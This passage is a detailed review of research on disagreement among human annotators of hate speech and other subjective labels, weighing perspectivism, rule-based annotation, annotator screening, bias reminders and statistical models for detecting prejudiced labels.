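Aroyo and Welty are convincing about the gadolinium sentence, on which careful readers differed, presumably without prejudice. But they also claim, much more broadly, that all truth outside mathematics is relative and amounts to something like consensus. Their own results fit this badly. Another sentence credited a physician with identifying the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts labelled it as saying that one causes the other, because they knew that to be true, while crowd workers read it literally and did not. Aroyo and Welty count this against the experts, and report overall accuracy of 81% for the crowd and 79% for the experts. Both judgments require that there be a fact about what a sentence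 expresses, which even an expert can get wrong.

If truth is a kind of consensus, a prejudice becomes true once enough people share it. The crowd truth method identifies bad workers as those who consistently disagree with the crowd and generally don't agree with any other worker. Nine prejudiced annotators out of 15 would easily pass this screening because they agree with each other, but a single Roma annotator might be screened out.

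In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right, when often two labels are both plausible. She cites a study of inferences between sentences that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. The usual definition of reliable data assumes that labels follow a given standard, and Plank asks which standard that is.

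Such arguments have led to perspectivism, the position that datasets and models should preserve annotators' differing judgments instead of reducing them to one label. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect many views of each item but may still combine them into one label. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels when they train or test a model. Cabitza and his co-authors advocate this for medicine as well as for language. In one study they cite, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images.

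Disagreement alone can't show that there is no single truth. A majority vote may represent radiologists' views poorly, but a patient either has the injury or doesn't, and a better scan or an operation may show who was right. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) call the ground-truth paradigm a "positivistic fallacy" for treating disagreement as noise, which is a fair criticism for some labels but not for others.

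Some variation in labels is also plain error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found labels that nobody would defend a month later, not even the annotators who had chosen them. Perspectivists accept that such errors exist. Plank calls for theoretical work on what separates an error from a hard case. Cabitza and colleagues list distinguishing subjectivity from error as an open problem, and add that researchers don't yet know when it is possible.

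Another reply is that somebody still has to act. A forum must either remove a post or leave it up, even when annotators disagree about it. Röttger and colleagues think there is no single objective truth about what is hateful, yet they defend prescriptive annotation because a platform needs software that behaves in one specified way. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* makes a related point by citing Edenberg and Wood, who observe that free societies find fair terms of cooperation without everyone agreeing on moral questions.

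This reply shows only that the forum has to make a single decision, which it can do without treating one label as true. The forum could keep every user's answer and remove any post that at least 30% of users find offensive. The post about number 12 would then be removed, but it would stay if the threshold were 50%. The survey result is the same either way, and the forum has to justify its choice of threshold as a policy.

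It might try to avoid the choice by hiding the post only from users who would be offended. Roma users would no longer see their neighbours warning each other about them, but the neighbours would still see the warnings.

### Ambiguity and conflicting values

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes disagreement caused by ambiguity from disagreement caused by polyphony. A text is ambiguous if readers lack the information to interpret it. In "I will take this bitch out", for example, "bitch" could refer to a woman or a dog. A text is polyphonic if its meaning is clear but it allows more than one valid judgment. The meaning of "I hate boomers" is clear, but people differ on whether a generation can be a target of hate speech.

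The post about number 12 has both features. An annotator who doesn't know who "those families" are can't tell whether the post concerns an ethnic group, and a note saying that they are Roma would clear this up. Sap and colleagues changed labels in a similar way by telling annotators a tweet's dialect. Even then, people may still disagree about whether a hint is bad enough to count as hate, and more context won't resolve that.

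The post's argument is also an enthymeme, meaning that it leaves a premise unstated. "Lock up your bikes" follows only if the reader supplies the premise that those families steal. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) separates inconsistencies, which come from difficult tasks and mental load, from genuine disagreement, which comes from differences in how people perceive and infer. A tired annotator might miss the premise, while a prejudiced one might supply it without noticing because she believes it.

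Her label is hard to place in either scheme. She understood the post and wasn't careless, so her disagreement with the others looks genuine. It makes the post polyphonic only if her judgment is valid, and Khurana and colleagues don't offer a test of validity. They treat a text as having a single valid reading when annotators are unanimous, but they also say that an overt call to exclude a group from society "should not" allow subjective interpretation. These criteria conflict when one annotator approves of excluding the group, because her approval counts as a new perspective for models to represent under the first criterion and as a mistake under the second.

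### Why calling a label prejudiced needs a standard

*Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) argues that treating each annotator's view as valid suits some tasks, but in hate speech detection it gives equal standing to every position on racism and sexism, including the racist and sexist ones.

Criticizing a label as prejudiced implies that another label would have been better. The labels themselves show only that annotators disagree, so judging one better than another requires an outside standard. But if all the annotators' views are equally valid, no standard can rank one above another, and there is no basis for objecting to the prejudiced label.

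Many perspectivists want to stop majorities from silencing minorities, and Cabitza and colleagues list giving a voice to people with minority views among the benefits of their approach. This aim is awkward when most annotators in a pool are free of prejudice, because the prejudiced ones are then a minority too.

Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, divides disagreement into a resolvable kind, which better instructions or data can reduce, and an irreducible kind, which follows annotators' race, gender or party and reflects "genuine evaluative differences rather than error". One of her sources for the irreducible kind is *Annotators with Attitudes*, which found that racist beliefs were the best predictor of how people rated anti-Black posts. Under her classification, those ratings would be one more perspective to model. She adds that the two kinds lie on a continuum and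 that her categories are guides to method, not claims about any particular disagreement.

The classification does no harm in her own work, which uses about 82,000 ratings from 5,575 American adults to predict how different audiences will react to political images, because a forecast that left out prejudiced people would be a bad one. It becomes a problem when a platform treats such ratings as instructions about what to remove.

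Strong perspectivism, in the sense of keeping every label, doesn't imply that all labels are equally good. A historian can preserve a racist letter without endorsing it. Better statistics don't remove the need for a standard either. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses models to test whether labels fit one shared truth or several, but a person's stable standard may be prejudiced.

Explaining why an annotator chose a label also doesn't settle whether the label is correct. Researchers can use a questionnaire to show that ratings vary with annotators' racist beliefs without assuming which posts are racist. To discount ratings because of those beliefs, they must also assume that the beliefs make people worse judges of racism. Most people would agree with this moral and factual judgment, but it doesn't come from the data.

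### Relying on an explicit rule

A written rule can supply the standard. If the forum's rule covers hints about an ethnic group, an annotator who calls the post harmless has misapplied it, and we can say so without a theory of offensiveness. A written rule is also public, which Röttger and colleagues count as a main benefit because people can read the belief behind the labels and challenge it.

The rule itself may be prejudiced. The forum's original rule allows the post, and careful annotators could all agree that it does. By that rule, the Roma users who call the post an attack are wrong. Anyone who argues that the rule is unfair to them needs a standard outside the rule, so the original difficulty arises again, this time about the rule rather than the label. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that choosing which belief to encode can leave out marginalised people.

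Rules can also produce agreement on labels that few readers would choose. Aroyo and Welty cite guidelines for a 2002 annotation project that required annotators to treat geographic relations as static. One sentence said that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos" in the nation's capital, and under this rule annotators had to label her as located in the capital. Aroyo and Welty write that such rules raise agreement by forcing people into choices they may not think are valid.

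No rule covers everything. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021, and Röttger and colleagues expect implicit biases to persist even where the guidance is explicit. Labels also depend on how a project turns its rule into questions. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* describes a study by Balagopalan and colleagues in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less willing to say that the outfit broke the code than that it matched the description. A forum that asked annotators only whether a post "mentions crime and an ethnic group", and then deleted every match, would probably delete more posts than the same annotators would if they had to enforce the rule themselves.

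### Giving targeted groups more authority

Cercas Curry and colleagues look for the standard in society instead. They separate offence, which is personal, from hate, which they think depends on whether a statement contains a stereotype or discriminates against a group. An American is more likely than a European to take offence at a burning American flag, and neither is mistaken. But stereotypes belong to a culture, and researchers can catalogue them as social facts. "Women need to be protected" is sexist on this account even if no reader minds it. Likewise, the post about number 12 draws on a well-known stereotype about Roma people even if 62% of users don't mind it.

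They add that people learn to recognise such statements through experience, which guidelines can't replace. If a minority with that experience disagrees with a majority without it, the two views shouldn't count equally. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites a similar argument from 2023 that majority vote may be systematically wrong when the group a statement targets is a minority among the annotators.

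This is a good reason to ask Roma users about the post. It is less clear whether their judgment is evidence of what the post means or is what makes the label correct. If it is evidence, they can be wrong, and someone needs another way to tell when they are. Cercas Curry and colleagues cite a finding that white annotators were far less competent than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. That finding is circular if competence was measured by agreement with Black annotators.

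If a group's judgment makes a label correct, the project needs a way to identify which groups have this authority. Suppose a forum user writes that the people in a street are prejudiced against Roma families, and the residents call the post an attack on them. The residents are the group the post targets, so the forum can deny them the final word only by reserving that authority for marginalised groups. The evidence that Roma people are marginalised comes from history and social research, not from anybody's labels. That may be a sound basis, but the appeal to targeted groups was meant to provide the outside standard, and here it depends on another one.

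Members of a targeted group also disagree with each other. A majority vote among Roma users would overrule the 10% who see no attack, much as the forum's majority overruled the group. Targeted people are not always the most sensitive, either. In the data from Giorgi and colleagues, some groups flagged less hate in attacks on themselves than other annotators did. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that it is probably impossible to recruit people with the right experience for every text, or even to know what that experience would be.

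### Changing only the group or the dialect

A more modest test checks whether annotators are consistent, by seeing if their labels change when the same text mentions a different group or is written in a different dialect. Researchers already run such tests on reward models and language models. These tests are appealing because nobody has to decide what is toxic, only that similar cases deserve similar labels.

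Suppose one version of the post says "those Roma families" and another says "those English families". If annotators call the English version toxic and the Roma version harmless, it is hard to think of a good reason for the difference. The test works best when different people see each version, because someone who saw both would probably guess its purpose. Using separate groups can reveal a bias in the pool, but not which annotators are responsible.

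But the group named in a sentence can change what the sentence means. Cercas Curry and colleagues would say that an annotator who calls the Roma version toxic and the English one harmless is right, because only the Roma version draws on an established stereotype about theft. The test gives her the same result as an annotator with the opposite labels. To tell them apart, the project has to decide which differences between groups are relevant, and a prejudiced annotator may disagree with its decision.

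Changing the dialect raises fewer doubts, since advice about a broken heater means the same in African American English as in Standard American English. But dialect can also suggest who is writing, and Khurana and colleagues point out that whether a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on the writer. In such cases, a change of label may be correct. The test is most convincing when everyone accepts that the group or dialect makes no difference, but this is rarely true of the texts whose labels are disputed.

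It also fails to detect annotators who are consistently lenient. An annotator who sees nothing wrong with politely worded hostility towards anyone passes. So does one who called only the English version toxic, learned that this was inconsistent, and changed that label to harmless.

These replies are more useful together. Roma users could show the forum that its rule permits the post about number 12, and the forum could extend the rule to hints about unnamed groups. An annotator who still called the post harmless would then be wrong by a public standard. Swapping the group in similar posts could show whether annotators apply the new rule evenly. A user who thought the new rule too strict could argue against it, and the forum would have to defend it with reasons, since its annotators' labels couldn't justify it.

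## Selecting and preparing annotators

If the forum extends its rule to hints about unnamed groups, it will need annotators who apply the rule evenly. It can choose them by their attitudes, politics or expertise, or it can hire whoever applies and try to change how they label. Few studies of these safeguards measured prejudice directly, so some of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as judging political statements.

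### Screening applicants by questionnaire

A project could give applicants a questionnaire such as the Modern Racism Scale and turn away those who score above a threshold. *Annotators with Attitudes* found, in its first study, a correlation of −0.57 between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts as racist. Given that correlation, and assuming both measures are normally distributed, turning away the highest-scoring fifth of applicants would raise the average rating by only 0.2 standard deviations. About 42% of the remaining annotators would still rate the posts as less racist than the average applicant did, while 18% of the people turned away would have rated them as more racist. Real scores bunch near the bottom of the scale, so these figures are rough.

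Screening would change the ratings of posts in African American English (AAE) even less. Annotators' racist beliefs correlated at only 0.09 with their ratings of those posts as racist, so the same threshold would lower the average rating by about 0.03 standard deviations.

Both estimates rely on honest answers. The participants in that study had finished labelling before they answered the questions, so they had no job to lose. An applicant who needs the work can easily guess the preferred answer to a question about whether discrimination still exists. *Measuring Social Biases of Crowd Workers using Counterfactual Queries* (2020) points out that people tend to give socially desirable answers in such surveys, and that a survey separate from the labelling task alerts workers that they are being evaluated. Some researchers instead use the implicit association test, which infers attitudes from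 how quickly people pair groups with words, but recent studies have questioned its effectiveness.

Another alternative is the counterfactual query, which changes only the group that an item mentions and so tests behaviour in the task itself.

An attitude threshold is also partly a political test. Racist beliefs correlated at 0.70 with conservative politics, so about nine in ten of the people turned away in the example would be more conservative than the average applicant. Some of them would have labelled the posts well, but would lose paid work because of a prediction about their labels.

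Crowd platforms already exclude people in ways that are hard to justify. Many requesters accept only workers with 5,000 approved tasks. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) estimates that reaching this number takes over two months of effort. It tested workers on sentiment analysis and coreference resolution (identifying which expressions refer to the same thing) and found that lower thresholds could still produce high-quality labels, although this depended on the task. The study concerns experience, not attitudes, but a requester who adopts a standard cutoff for racist beliefs could also exclude people who would label well.

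Whether screening removes errors depends on what the labels are meant to record. If they record how the forum's users react to the post about number 12, prejudiced users belong in the sample, and screening them out would raise the share who find it offensive from 38% to 45%. If they record whether the post breaks the rule, leaving out people who can't or won't apply the rule loses nothing.

Whoever sets the threshold also has to decide which attitude to measure, and Hettiachchi and colleagues note that requesters have biases of their own. Even a sensible choice could easily fail. In the study's results on misogynistic tweets, hostile sexism had no clear relationship with how many tweets workers tagged, though a project worried about misogyny would probably screen for it. If the project instead screened on the trait that best predicted agreement with the experts, it would turn away people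 with high moral integrity.

### Recording attitudes instead of excluding people

A project can ask the same questions without excluding anyone. If it stores each annotator's answers with their labels, researchers can check whether the labels on a topic vary with annotators' attitudes, and compare results with and without the annotators who scored high. Excluding people makes this impossible because their labels are never collected. Annotators also have less reason to lie when their job doesn't depend on the answers. Hube and colleagues suggested in 2018 that projects could discount the labels of strongly biased workers, which is easy to reverse if the project keeps the original labels.

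*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) adapts a 12-item checklist for business decisions into questions for people designing a labelling task. The questions include whether workers' preconceptions could influence them, whether the task is likely to bring stereotypes to mind, and whether workers can see other people's judgments. Designers should ideally go through the list before collecting any data, when they can still change the task.

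They tried the checklist on their own project, in which crowd workers rated search results on a seven-point scale from strongly opposing to strongly supporting one side of a debate. The checklist led them to suspect that workers would read their own opinions into the results, so they also asked workers for their stances. In a pilot on debates about zoos and social networking sites, 109 workers gave 1,994 ratings. Workers' stances correlated at 0.27 with their average ratings, and agreement between workers was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21.

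For the main study, Draws and colleagues kept only search results that took a clear side. They also required workers to have a higher approval rate and "Master" status, which Mechanical Turk gives to workers with a strong record. The correlation fell to −0.07, which was not statistically significant, and alpha rose to 0.79. Because they made both changes at once, the results can't show which one helped. With only 56 workers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.20.

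Dropping ambiguous items makes sense when the goal is a set of clearly opinionated web pages. A hate speech project that did the same would discard posts like the one about number 12, so its software would never learn to handle them.

Few researchers seem to check for such problems. Draws and colleagues examined 27 crowdsourcing papers from 2018 to 2020 and judged that workers' preconceptions could have affected the labels in 16 of them. Only eight papers discussed any cognitive bias as a possible influence on their data.

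Storing data on annotators' attitudes creates a privacy risk that lasts longer than the project. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, warn that combined details can reveal sensitive traits even when a dataset uses pseudonyms. An annotator whose age, country and racist-beliefs score are public could lose future work if someone identified them. A project can reduce the risk by publishing only group summaries and letting approved researchers analyse the individual records, although this would make the labels harder for outsiders to check.

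### Balancing the pool

Balancing keeps people with different views and controls how many people with each view take part. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe a system by Barbosa and Chen (2019) that lets requesters choose a balanced or a skewed mix of workers. *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023) reports preliminary evidence that combining labels from a mixed group of workers may reduce political bias when workers identify political content.

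A balanced pool doesn't guarantee a balanced vote on each post. If a project collects five labels per post from a pool with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, one party always supplies at least three of the five. On a post that divides people strictly by party, the gold label then depends on which party has the majority. Collecting an even number of labels, half from each party, avoids this but produces ties that the project has to break.

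Projects usually balance annotators by demographic group, which is a poor substitute for balancing them by attitude because race predicts ratings only weakly. A pool with the right proportion of each race could still contain too many people who see nothing wrong with prejudiced posts.

The right mix of annotators also depends on the purpose of the annotation. A survey needs annotators who resemble the forum's users, but when annotators are applying a rule, it makes little sense to aim for equal numbers of prejudiced and unprejudiced people.

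### Expert annotators

Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, compared experts with crowd workers. The experts, who were feminist and anti-racism activists, labelled 6,909 tweets for racism and sexism, and crowd workers then labelled the same tweets.

| Labels | Racism | Sexism | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.41% | 13.08% | 0.70% | 84.19% |
| Crowd, majority vote | 5.80% | 19.00% | 1.50% | 71.94% |
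| Crowd, unanimous labels only | 0.69% | 14.02% | 0.11% | 85.15% |

The crowd's majority label was "racism" about four times as often as the experts' label, which will surprise anyone who expects untrained people to overlook racism. Perhaps some workers treated any hostile mention of race as racism. But the conditions also differed. Experts could skip tweets they were unsure about, while the crowd saw only tweets that experts had labelled and had to label every one.

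Waseem also trained classifiers on each set of labels. With all features included, the F1 score was 90.8 for the experts' labels and 86.4 for the crowd's, and Waseem concludes that systems trained on expert labels do better. However, each classifier was tested on labels from the same group that labelled its training data, so the scores show that the experts' labels were easier to predict, which could be true even if the experts were wrong.

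The experts' labels were also easier to predict because the experts used "neither" more often. Waseem's baseline scored 77.8 on the experts' labels and 70.8 on the crowd's, exactly what a program would score by giving every tweet the most common label. Any classifier therefore started 7 points higher on the experts' labels. Measured from the baseline, the classifier trained on the crowd's labels learned more, gaining 15.6 points compared with 13.0 for the one trained on the experts' labels.

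Expertise has other limits. The activists had taken a side on the questions they were labelling, and may have noticed sexism that others miss or seen it where others reasonably don't. One of the classifiers that Davidson and colleagues found to flag Black-aligned tweets more often was trained on their labels, so a project that hired only annotators with anti-racist views could still produce a dataset biased against AAE.

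The crowd's unanimous labels agreed fairly well with the experts' (a kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the majority labels). Waseem therefore suggests saving experts' time by sending them mainly the tweets on which the crowd disagrees. This would work for difficult tweets but not for a shared prejudice, because experts would not see the posts that the crowd unanimously mislabels. In the earlier pool where 60% of annotators are prejudiced, three annotators would agree on about a quarter of the hostile posts without slurs, and 56% of those unanimous labels would be wrong.

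### Reminders about bias

In *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019) tested ways to reduce bias without changing the pool of workers, using a task like the one they described in 2018. Hettiachchi and colleagues describe two of these methods. One, an "awareness reminder", asked workers to consider how controversial the topics were and to remember that their own opinions could affect their labels. The other, called social projection, asked workers to label each statement as they thought most other workers would.

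Reminders are easy to give, and some evidence suggests that awareness helps. *Race, Gender and Beauty* (2020) cites research in which crowd workers became less biased after learning of their own biases. It also describes racial bias among professional basketball referees, which persisted after a study revealed it but disappeared once the study had received extensive media coverage.

People can overcorrect, though. *Race, Gender and Beauty* reports an online hiring experiment in which participants unexpectedly favoured women but still showed the expected biases by race and attractiveness. The researchers suggest that participants took it for a test of gender bias and tried too hard to avoid that bias, without thinking about race or attractiveness. Their data can't confirm this, but if they are right, a reminder about prejudice against Roma people might lead annotators to flag harmless posts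 about Roma families along with the hostile ones, and might not improve their labelling of posts about other groups. Counting only missed attacks would hide the wrongly flagged posts and make the reminder look successful.

The effect of a reminder may also wear off before annotators finish labelling. *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026) notes that workshops, perspective-taking exercises and implicit bias training can raise awareness in the short term, but that the effects often fade without reinforcement, so repeating the reminder every fifty posts might help. Its wording also needs care, because prompts that rely on biased assumptions can entrench stereotypes.

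A reminder also relies on annotators wanting to keep their opinions out of the labels. Someone who believes that Roma families steal bikes may regard this as knowledge and see no bias to correct.

### Predicting other people's judgments

Social projection doesn't require annotators to recognise their own bias. Hettiachchi and colleagues report that it led to more consistent labels in experiments by Hube and colleagues. But when most workers share a prejudice, an unprejudiced annotator who correctly predicts their answer will also give the prejudiced label.

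Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, tested a similar method on 1,590 American Democrats and Republicans. Participants all had the same definition of an argument and used a slider to judge whether short statements on controversial topics were arguments, from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely). The researchers chose statements that had divided the parties in a pilot study, such as "More guns equals less crime", followed by a supporting sentence.

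In the first experiment, the 1,260 participants then predicted a range for the average answer of a group of half Democrats and half Republicans. Some could earn a bonus if the true average fell inside their range, with a larger bonus for a narrower range. The bonus made no noteworthy difference. The table shows the average judgments and the average midpoints of the predicted ranges.

| Statements | Democrats' judgment | Republicans' judgment | Democrats' prediction | Republicans' prediction |
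|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting a Democratic position | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Supporting a Republican position | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The difference between the parties, measured by medians, fell from 0.15 to 0.02 for the Democratic statements and from 0.14 to 0.01 for the Republican ones.

But the two parties sometimes agreed on a wrong prediction. Both predicted that the average judgment of the Democratic statements would be less than 0.6, when it was about 0.67. A second experiment, with 330 people, asked for separate predictions about Democrats and Republicans. It showed that participants' predictions were too low because they overestimated how firmly Republicans would reject Democratic arguments, not just because they were choosing the middle of the scale.

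This error limits when the method is worth using. Predictions vary less from person to person than judgments do, so a few give a steadier average. But collecting more predictions doesn't remove a mistake that most people make, while the random error in judgments shrinks as more are collected. Jakobsen and colleagues found that predictions came closer than the same number of judgments to the average judgment of all participants only with fewer than 19 annotators per statement, or up to about 40 if they all came from one party. Most projects use five or fewer, so the method could still be useful to them.

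The method works for finding out how a population would answer, but not for getting annotators to apply a definition correctly. The researchers had picked statements they thought met the definition of an argument, so by their own standard the right answer was close to 1. For the Democratic statements, the predictions were further from 1 than the judgments were.

Asking some Roma users to judge the post about number 12 would be more reliable than asking the forum's annotators to predict how Roma users would judge it. If Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other, annotators will probably also misjudge a minority they rarely meet, and those who dislike Roma people may misjudge them the most.

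### Working in pairs

Annotators might also label more carefully if someone with different views could see their work. *PairWise* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues) describes a system in which two crowd workers label the same social media post at the same time. Each sees the other's cursor, answers and political leaning. They say whether the post is political, choose the guidelines that apply and write down their reasons. The design draws on psychological research suggesting that people show less bias when they must justify their decisions to someone they know and consider entitled to judge them.

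The researchers planned to compare this with a reminder-style remedy but had no results when they described the system. In two sets of randomised experiments, another team found that interaction between paired workers with different perspectives reduced bias on some tasks but not others. They found no conclusive evidence that these pairs reduce bias more than like-minded pairs do.

Pairing can also make the labels less informative. A worker who sees a partner's answer may copy it, a risk on the checklist by Draws and colleagues. A Roma annotator might also have to defend her reading of a post, without extra pay, to a stranger who dislikes Roma people.

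### Written reflection

Arzberger and colleagues asked 30 crowd workers to examine their own perspectives in writing, a method they call reflexive annotating, and interviewed five of them afterwards. Participants first named their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and noted how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretary job and one for beauty products. Finally, they went back to each advertisement, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, marked which parts of their identity had influenced that impression and explained how.

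Some participants noticed things they had missed. One woman had rated the job advertisement "very fair", then realised that requiring native English speakers would exclude people who had learned the language perfectly. A white man wrote that he sometimes found it hard to relate to the experiences of ethnic minorities. People also drew on different parts of their identity for different texts. One participant judged the job advertisement as a woman and the beauty advertisement as a Black African, which a fixed demographic profile wouldn't have shown.

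These examples show people reconsidering, but they aren't evidence that the method reduces bias. The study had no comparison group and did not measure the accuracy of the ratings. Arzberger and colleagues also chose texts with obvious fairness problems, and people may notice new details in any text when they think about it longer. A prejudiced annotator could use the exercise to write a more elaborate defence of her first label. Even so, a project could check her written reason against its rule, which it can't do with a label alone.

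The exercise was hard on some participants. One man became emotional when he recalled his childhood, and a woman felt guilty about the advantages that being white had given her. Others wrote almost nothing (one man's whole explanation was "Women"), perhaps because they found the questions too personal or were in a hurry.

The method is also slow. Participants spent an average of 32 minutes on two texts and were paid £9 an hour. At that pace, five labels for each of 10,000 posts would cost about £120,000 in pay, though the total would be lower if annotators stayed on, because they would do the opening exercises only once. Arzberger and colleagues suggest reserving the method for high-stakes or morally complex cases, so a project would first need a way to identify them.

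## Using disagreement to detect biased labels

Researchers can use questionnaires, reminders and written reflection before or during labeling. They can also look for bias afterwards by comparing how different annotators labeled the same posts, but only if the project kept enough of its records.

### What a project has to keep

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes four levels of detail in published datasets. Most contain one gold label per text. Some give the share of annotators who chose each label. Others list every label with an anonymous annotator ID, and a few add what annotators reported about themselves, such as their race or answers to a survey about values.

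Anonymous annotator ID numbers can show patterns that vote shares don't. Suppose five people label three hostile posts about Roma families, and each post gets two "toxic" votes. The vote shares are the same no matter who cast which vote. But if the same three people voted "not toxic" every time, they may share an attitude towards Roma people. If a different three did so each time, the posts are probably just ambiguous.

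Prabhakaran and colleagues also measured how well each annotator's labels agreed with the majority's in three datasets. When annotators judged whether Reddit comments expressed disgust, 27 of the 82 had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. In a dataset of positive and negative opinions, the average kappa was 0.37 for Black annotators and 0.42 for white annotators. Differences by gender and politics were not significant. The racial gap was only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The published test (p = 0.03) also uses about 2,390 observations, although the dataset has only 1,481 annotators, so the p-value is hard to trust.

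Prabhakaran and colleagues urge projects to release annotator-level labels, preferably without names, and to describe how they recruited annotators and assigned posts to them. If one group happened to get the nastier posts, it would look stricter than it was. They recommend releasing annotators' backgrounds only when a project can do so responsibly. Their opinion dataset included one non-binary annotator and two Middle Eastern ones, so someone who knew that a non-binary acquaintance had worked on the project could pick out all of that person's labels. Merging small categories before release would prevent this, but it would also hide some of the groups that researchers most want to study.

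Projects should also have annotators label some posts twice, ideally weeks apart. Two people with identical views and equal care would disagree about as often as each contradicts their own earlier labels. If annotators contradict themselves on 10% of repeated posts but disagree with each other on 25%, careless mistakes can't explain all the disagreement.

### Separating strictness from bias against a group

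Suppose a project collects posts in African American English (AAE) and matches each with a Standard American English post on the same subject. Three groups of annotators label all the posts.

| Annotators | AAE posts flagged | Matched posts flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Group B | 35% | 30% | 5 points |
| Group C | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

Groups A and C flag the same share of AAE posts, so someone who looked only at those posts would consider them equally biased. But group C is strict with everything. Group A treats the matched posts just as group B does and becomes stricter only when a post is in AAE. The gap between A and B that is specific to AAE is:

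(60 − 30) − (35 − 30) = 25 percentage points

The gap could still be due to chance if the groups labelled few posts. If each percentage for groups A and B comes from 100 separate labels, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 43 points. With 20 labels each, it would include zero. The interval would also be wider if a few annotators supplied most of the labels.

Even a precise estimate of the gap wouldn't show which group is right. If 35% of the AAE posts were toxic, group B would have the right rate; if 60% were, group A would; and if 10% were, both would flag too many. The gap would be 25 points in all three cases. Matching posts by subject doesn't settle this, because two posts about the same football match can differ in how hostile they are. Writing every post in both dialects would make group A's labels harder to defend, but changing the dialect can also change what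 a word means.

The gap doesn't show why the groups disagree either, since group A may simply be unfamiliar with the dialect. But the comparison does identify the posts on which A and B disagree, and the project could ask AAE speakers to review them. It could also check whether the gap shrinks when group A gets an explanation of the dialect.

### A model of where disagreement comes from

This comparison requires someone to suspect a particular bias first. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* offers a more general method, adapted from survey research and psychological testing, which treat an observed answer as a true value plus error. Its first version assumes that each item has one correct label:

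tendency to label correctly = true value + item difficulty + annotator's stable tendency + momentary error

Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here i is the annotator, j the item and t the occasion. A standard curve turns this tendency into a probability between 0 and 1. β represents difficulty that all annotators share, such as when a post is full of obscure slang. ρ represents errors that persist from week to week, such as those an annotator makes because she lacks some relevant knowledge. σ represents errors that vary by occasion, such as a mistake she may make today because she is tired but might not make tomorrow.

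The second version allows annotators to differ about what the correct label is:

annotator's own truth = shared interpretation + her departure from it

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

The label an annotator gives depends on this personal truth, difficulty, her stable tendency and momentary error. Two annotators who both notice that a comment is sarcastic differ in δ if only one of them thinks sarcasm is offensive. If a third also thinks sarcasm is offensive but keeps failing to notice it, that failure belongs in ρ.

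The researchers list ideological bias among the causes of ρ. Because ρ is a single number per annotator, it can represent a bias that affects every item, but not the bias of an annotator who makes mistakes only on posts about migrants. Most of her mistakes would end up in σ in the first version, as if they were momentary lapses, and in δ in the second, as part of her own truth. To detect her bias, researchers could add a term for how each annotator's labels change when a post concerns migrants. The 25-point gap in the AAE example is a simple estimate of such a term for a group.

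### Testing for one truth or several

The researchers tried the model on the 500 sentence pairs from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, whose four annotators had also judged one another's reasons. The test predicts whether a judge accepts a label and its reason:

log-odds of acceptance = overall level + labeller + judge + item + labeller–judge pair

If there is one shared truth, the item effects should vary much more than the labeller and pair effects, because annotators would disagree mainly when an item is confusing. If there are several truths, the labeller and pair effects should vary more, since people with similar interpretations would keep accepting each other's reasons.

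| Source of variation | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Labeller–judge pair | 0.23 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* concludes that individual truths describe these data better. That is hard to reconcile with its own criterion, because the labeller and pair variances are both well below the item variance. Only the judge variance is larger, and it may just reflect that some people accept almost any reason. It is also estimated from only four people. A rough 95% interval would run from about 0.4 to 16, so the judge variance could easily be smaller than the item variance.

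The other results depend on what counts as an error. When an error meant departing from the consensus label, errors varied more across items (0.55) than across annotators (0.09). When it meant that an annotator later rejected her own reason, errors varied a lot across annotators (1.41) and hardly at all across items. Under the first definition, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items. But the researchers called an item ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, so some labels on these items were bound to differ from the consensus.

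The study doesn't really measure momentary error, because nobody labelled the same pair twice and the two "trials" in the analysis are two ways of scoring the same label.

The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to toxic language, where disagreement depends more on people's values, but the design is more useful. If annotators gave reasons for their labels on posts about Roma families and then judged each other's reasons, prejudiced annotators might accept one another's reasons and reject everyone else's. The pair effects would show this pattern. But the researchers point out that people who share a shortcut, training or expertise can produce the same pattern, so someone would still have to read the reasons.

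### Predicting each annotator's labels

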